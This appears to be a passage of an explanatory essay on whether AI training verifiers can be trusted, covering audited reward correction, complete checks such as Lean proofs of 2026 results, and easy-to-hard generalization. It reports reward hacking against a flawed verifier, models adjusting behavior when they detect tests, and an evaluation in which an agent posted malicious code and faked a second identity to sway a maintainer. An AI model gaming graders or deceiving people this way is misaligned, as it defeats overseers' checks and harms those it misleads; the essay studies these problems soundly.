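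These results rule out a guarantee that holds whatever the correct answers are, but outside knowledge can narrow down what those answers could be. In the earlier second-largest-number problem, the faulty program sorts the list and returns the next-to-last element. That program would have been correct if the task had counted repeated numbers separately. A reader who understands the word "distinct" in the problem knows that it doesn't, but that knowledge doesn't come from the rewards. Similarly, monitors can catch a lookup table because people already know that storing the expected outputs isn't solving the problem. On a research-level proof, people could still recognize a crude trick but might not know whether a particular step is valid.

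The other assumptions matter less. Allowing the verifier to reject correct responses adds possible truths, which makes the monitor's task no easier. The verifier would no longer be fixed if a developer added tests partway through training, but this would help only if the new tests were right and someone knew they were.

### What audits can add

Moya and colleagues use audits, which reveal whether an accepted response is correct, to change the training updates. The obvious change is to lower the probability of the wrong responses that the audits found, but the same parameters also affect correct responses. In a small simulation, this change at first made both correct and wrong responses rarer.

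They therefore remove the part of the push that would change how fast total acceptance grows. Let *g* be the gradient of expected reward, *p*_A the probability of the wrong responses found by audits, and λ the strength of the correction. The term added to each update is

$$u = -\lambda \left( I - \frac{g g^\top}{\lVert g \rVert^2} \right) \nabla p_A$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. Since the correction leaves the growth of acceptance unchanged, any probability it takes from wrong responses goes to correct ones. If the audits cover every wrong response the model produces and the correction stays effective throughout, the wrong share at time *t* is at most

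$$e^{-\lambda\kappa t} q(0) + \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\right)$$

Here *D* is a limit on how strongly ordinary training favors wrong responses over correct ones, and κ measures how well the correction works. The effect of the starting share fades, leaving a limit of *D*/(4λκ), which halves when λ doubles.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. The task was to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so a model could pass by copying it. They first fine-tuned the model on examples of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses, then ran GRPO for 20 rounds with five random seeds. With ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. With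 the correction, accuracy was 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

The contrast is large, but the conditions were favorable. One flaw worked on every prompt, so a label on one response gave information about all the others. Weak tests often fail differently on each problem, and labeling a quarter of the accepted responses might then help much less. The audits were also error-free. Even auditing a quarter would be a lot of work for people. If the verifier had accepted half of the 5.3 million responses in R1-Zero's training, people would have had to audit more than 660,000. Moya and colleagues didn't report results for smaller shares.

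A developer can audit a random sample of accepted responses and weight each one to represent those nobody examined. This works only if every accepted response has some chance of being audited. If experts can judge only the easier problems, responses to the hardest ones are never audited, and the method's guarantee doesn't cover them. The auditor must also be reliable. If the verifier and the auditor accept the same wrong proof, the weighted estimate counts it as correct, and the impossibility argument applies to the two of them together.

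### Problems with a complete check

Some problems need no auditor because the check covers everything a correct answer requires. Multiplying 83 by 97 confirms that they are factors of 8,051. Checking two 135-digit factors of a 270-digit number by schoolbook multiplication takes about 18,000 single-digit multiplications, which is trivial for a computer. Finding those factors is vastly harder.

Points on an elliptic curve can be checked the same way. Suppose a model reports that *x* = 129/100 and *y* = 383/1000 satisfy *y*² = *x*³ − 2. Both sides equal 0.146689, so the point is on the curve. A harder curve may have solutions with hundreds of digits, which makes the arithmetic longer but no less certain. The impossibility result does not apply here, because the task is defined so that no wrong answer can be accepted.

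A check like this is complete only for one particular claim. The arithmetic shows that a point is on the curve, but it can't show that the curve has no other points, because that claim covers infinitely many cases and requires a proof. Many claims in research mathematics are of this kind. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classifies only 78 of the 372 results in a large OpenAI release as counterexamples, and most of the rest as general proofs. Lean can completely check proofs of such claims, if the formal statement is right.

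"This program is correct" is also a claim about every input, and a test suite only samples the inputs. A function of two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take about 585 years. Random testing finds common mistakes quickly but often misses rare ones. A program that fails on 0.1% of inputs passes 100 random tests about 90% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 tests to bring that below 5%. The slow tree program from the audit of contest tests fails only on inputs so unusual that random testing would practically never produce one. Larger programs usually have more of these unusual cases, so harder problems can make a test suite less reliable without affecting a check by multiplication.

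Even a complete check covers only the answer, so a model that found a number's factors on the internet would pass too.

### Research mathematics in 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. The hypothesis says where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that there was no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take a person almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day.

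Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took about a day to verify. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified on November 21 that both the statement and the proof were correct. People had to judge only a very short statement, which was already in Mathlib. It says that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Experts had already vetted this statement, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

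Programs did the rest of the checking, and Sutherland (2026) published a log of it in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files had compiled by late afternoon, UTC, on the day of the release. The independent checker nanoda accepted the full proof in 28 minutes, and con-leche, the checker with its own correctness proof, took just over three minutes. No checker rejected the proof, but older versions of con-leche and a similar checker couldn't process one kind of definition, and another checker ran out of its default allowance on five files, which passed once Sutherland raised the limit.

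Those running times exclude a lot of preparation. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes starting work on con-leche only that summer, when AI models were finding a spate of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked to. This is one developer's observation, but it suggests the danger was still mostly theoretical in December 2026.

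On the day Alpöge released the proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that set out to prove a generalized form of the same hypothesis. According to Torres, another mathematician had already spent months going through the draft. Roughly eight hours after posting it, Vakil updated the post to say that readers using AI models had pointed out problems. AI can evidently speed up expert reading a great deal. But while an expert can confirm a reported gap by studying one passage, eight hours without any reports would have been little evidence that the whole draft was correct.

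OpenAI's October 6 release mixed the two kinds of evidence. It contained 722 papers on 372 problems, and about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena. OpenAI withdrew three papers within 24 hours because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). By October 10, it had repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. At that point, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. More than a month after the release, Xena wrote that many of the papers had still not been through all the necessary checks.

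None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, but this is weak evidence that the code made a difference. Three papers chosen at random would all lack it about one time in six. Xena also attributes all three withdrawals to a sign error, so the withdrawals may not be independent.

The number of problems OpenAI tried is a better reason to want the code. According to Leech and colleagues, the model attempted about 4,000 problems and OpenAI reported results on 372. If wrong proofs passed OpenAI's own checks for 1% of the problems the model failed to solve, about 37 of the 372 results would be wrong, or one in ten. At 0.1%, about four would be wrong. We can't tell which rate is closer from a handful of withdrawals in the first few days, because readers had barely started checking the proofs.

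Errors can also spread from one paper to another. The release includes a 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new results from the release, both of which Leech and colleagues described as unconfirmed. If each of the three papers had an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole argument would have about an 86% chance of holding. By contrast, another paper in the release, a partial result toward the Riemann hypothesis, had a nine-line formal statement built on Mathlib's definition, and someone outside OpenAI had already repeated the Lean check.

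Running a check can also be a problem. When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, who writes Xena, to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he saw it compile, and he could compile it only on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Lean also can't settle what problem was meant to be solved. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented both a written proof and a Lean proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down. Besides the mismatch that Bastounis and colleagues reported between the two proofs, there was a dispute about whether the result qualifies for the prize. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that it seems eligible only through a controversial loophole. Having more kernels accept the answer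 would not resolve this dispute, because people disagree about the question.

### Training on easy problems and scoring on hard ones

If people can reliably label only easy problems, a developer might train a model on those and hope that it generalizes to hard ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) tested this on MATH, which sorts competition problems into five difficulty levels. The researchers treated levels 1 to 3, a little under half of the problems, as easy and provided their solutions and answers, but provided only the questions for levels 4 and 5. They wanted to know whether a model that evaluates solutions generalizes to harder problems better than a model that writes them. If it does, an evaluator trained on easy problems could supply rewards on hard ones.

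But MATH has answers for levels 4 and 5 too. Hiding them during training simulates not knowing the answers, but researchers still need them to measure the result. The experiment can therefore show that a method works on problems slightly harder than its training data, but people have to assume that it keeps working on problems no one can grade.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, models given easy examples did almost as well on hard questions as models given hard examples, even when the easy ones were third-grade problems and the hard ones were college problems. Part of the paper's case for easy data is that labels for hard problems are unreliable, since people with or working toward a PhD can get up to 40% of some specialized physics problems wrong.

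Test labels can be wrong too. Suppose an answer key is wrong on 20% of the hard problems because its writers made natural mistakes. A model that solves every problem scores 80%. A model trained on hard data with the same mistakes might learn to repeat them and score up to 100%. Comparing the two scores would make hard training data look better than it is, and easy data worse. If the errors were random misprints, neither model would reproduce them and the comparison would be fair, although both scores would be too low.

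Results also vary between tasks. In a chess experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) trained models only on correct solutions to puzzles below a certain difficulty rating. The models did well on easy puzzles but underperformed on hard ones. According to the paper, the ratings reflect what people find difficult, which may not be what is difficult for a model.

The more recent study by Kordi, Nayak and colleagues avoids that problem by estimating difficulty from the results of thousands of models. But this makes a correct answer key even more important, because questions with wrong keys end up rated among the hardest. The hardest group may then contain an unusual number of questions on which a high score is a bad sign.

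Researchers could get reliable labels for hard problems by choosing ones whose answers can be checked completely. They could train a model on easy problems with an ordinary verifier, then score it on theorems that few people could prove but whose statements experts have vetted. This would measure whether ability carries over to hard problems without an expert grader. The results would be weaker evidence about problems that lack a complete check, because a model could learn to behave differently when it expects its errors to go unnoticed. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, has said that models already notice tests and adjust to what they believe the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

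### Is checking easier than solving?

The best-known case for optimism is Jason Wei's July 2025 essay *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*. Wei, then at OpenAI, observes that many tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to fill in but only moments to check. He allows for exceptions. One, given in a copy of the essay's announcement on OKX's trending topics page, *Trendaavat aiheet*, is adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum is about as much work as finding it.

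*凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (NOTA6, 2026), a Chinese summary of Wei's essay, describes the "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A task is easy to verify if it has an objective answer, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results correlate closely with real quality, and different solutions can be ranked by score. People can make a task easier to verify by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests.

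The Riemann proof is a very strong example for Wei, since programs took minutes to check a proof that nobody could read in a decade. But Wei requires the verdict to track real quality, and most problems with test suites and grading models arise because it doesn't. Training against such a verifier may still produce responses that pass, even if they aren't good.

Preparation is also limited, because writing an answer key usually requires solving the problem, and writing tests requires a trusted way to get the expected outputs. But a mathematician can write a formal statement without knowing how to prove it. Formal statements may therefore be the most useful preparation for problems beyond human ability, at least where the definitions already exist.

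Christiano gave a much more pessimistic view in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. As Field (2026) paraphrases the argument in *'Sock puppets'*, training rewards models for scoring high instead of for helping people, and as models become more complex they learn to game the grading. Christiano's example came from an AISI evaluation in which a Claude agent had posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a task, and a human maintainer was blocking it. The agent created a second identity, posing as a user of the product, to persuade the maintainer that the code was reasonable.

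This behavior is alarming, but a single case can't show that training on graded tasks caused it. The paired training runs by Helff and colleagues are better evidence for that part of the argument, but they also show its limits, since the stricter verifier prevented the shortcut. Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) summarizes an interview in which Christiano said that fixing reward hacks and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. None of the experiments so far can test that last forecast, because it is about systems that don't exist yet.

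The two positions are more compatible than they sound, because Wei is mainly concerned with how much work it takes to check a solution, and Christiano with what happens when training searches through millions of responses for whatever passes. A check can take little work and be accurate on honest attempts, but still fail on responses that training has selected for passing it.

Checking a program can be far harder than writing it. A few lines of code can search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop if they find one. Deciding whether that program ever stops is equivalent to settling Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. A verifier could accept only programs that come with a proof of how they behave, but the model would then have to write the proof as well, and someone would still have to specify what the program should do. Most software,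 and nearly all work outside mathematics, has no specification complete enough for such a proof.
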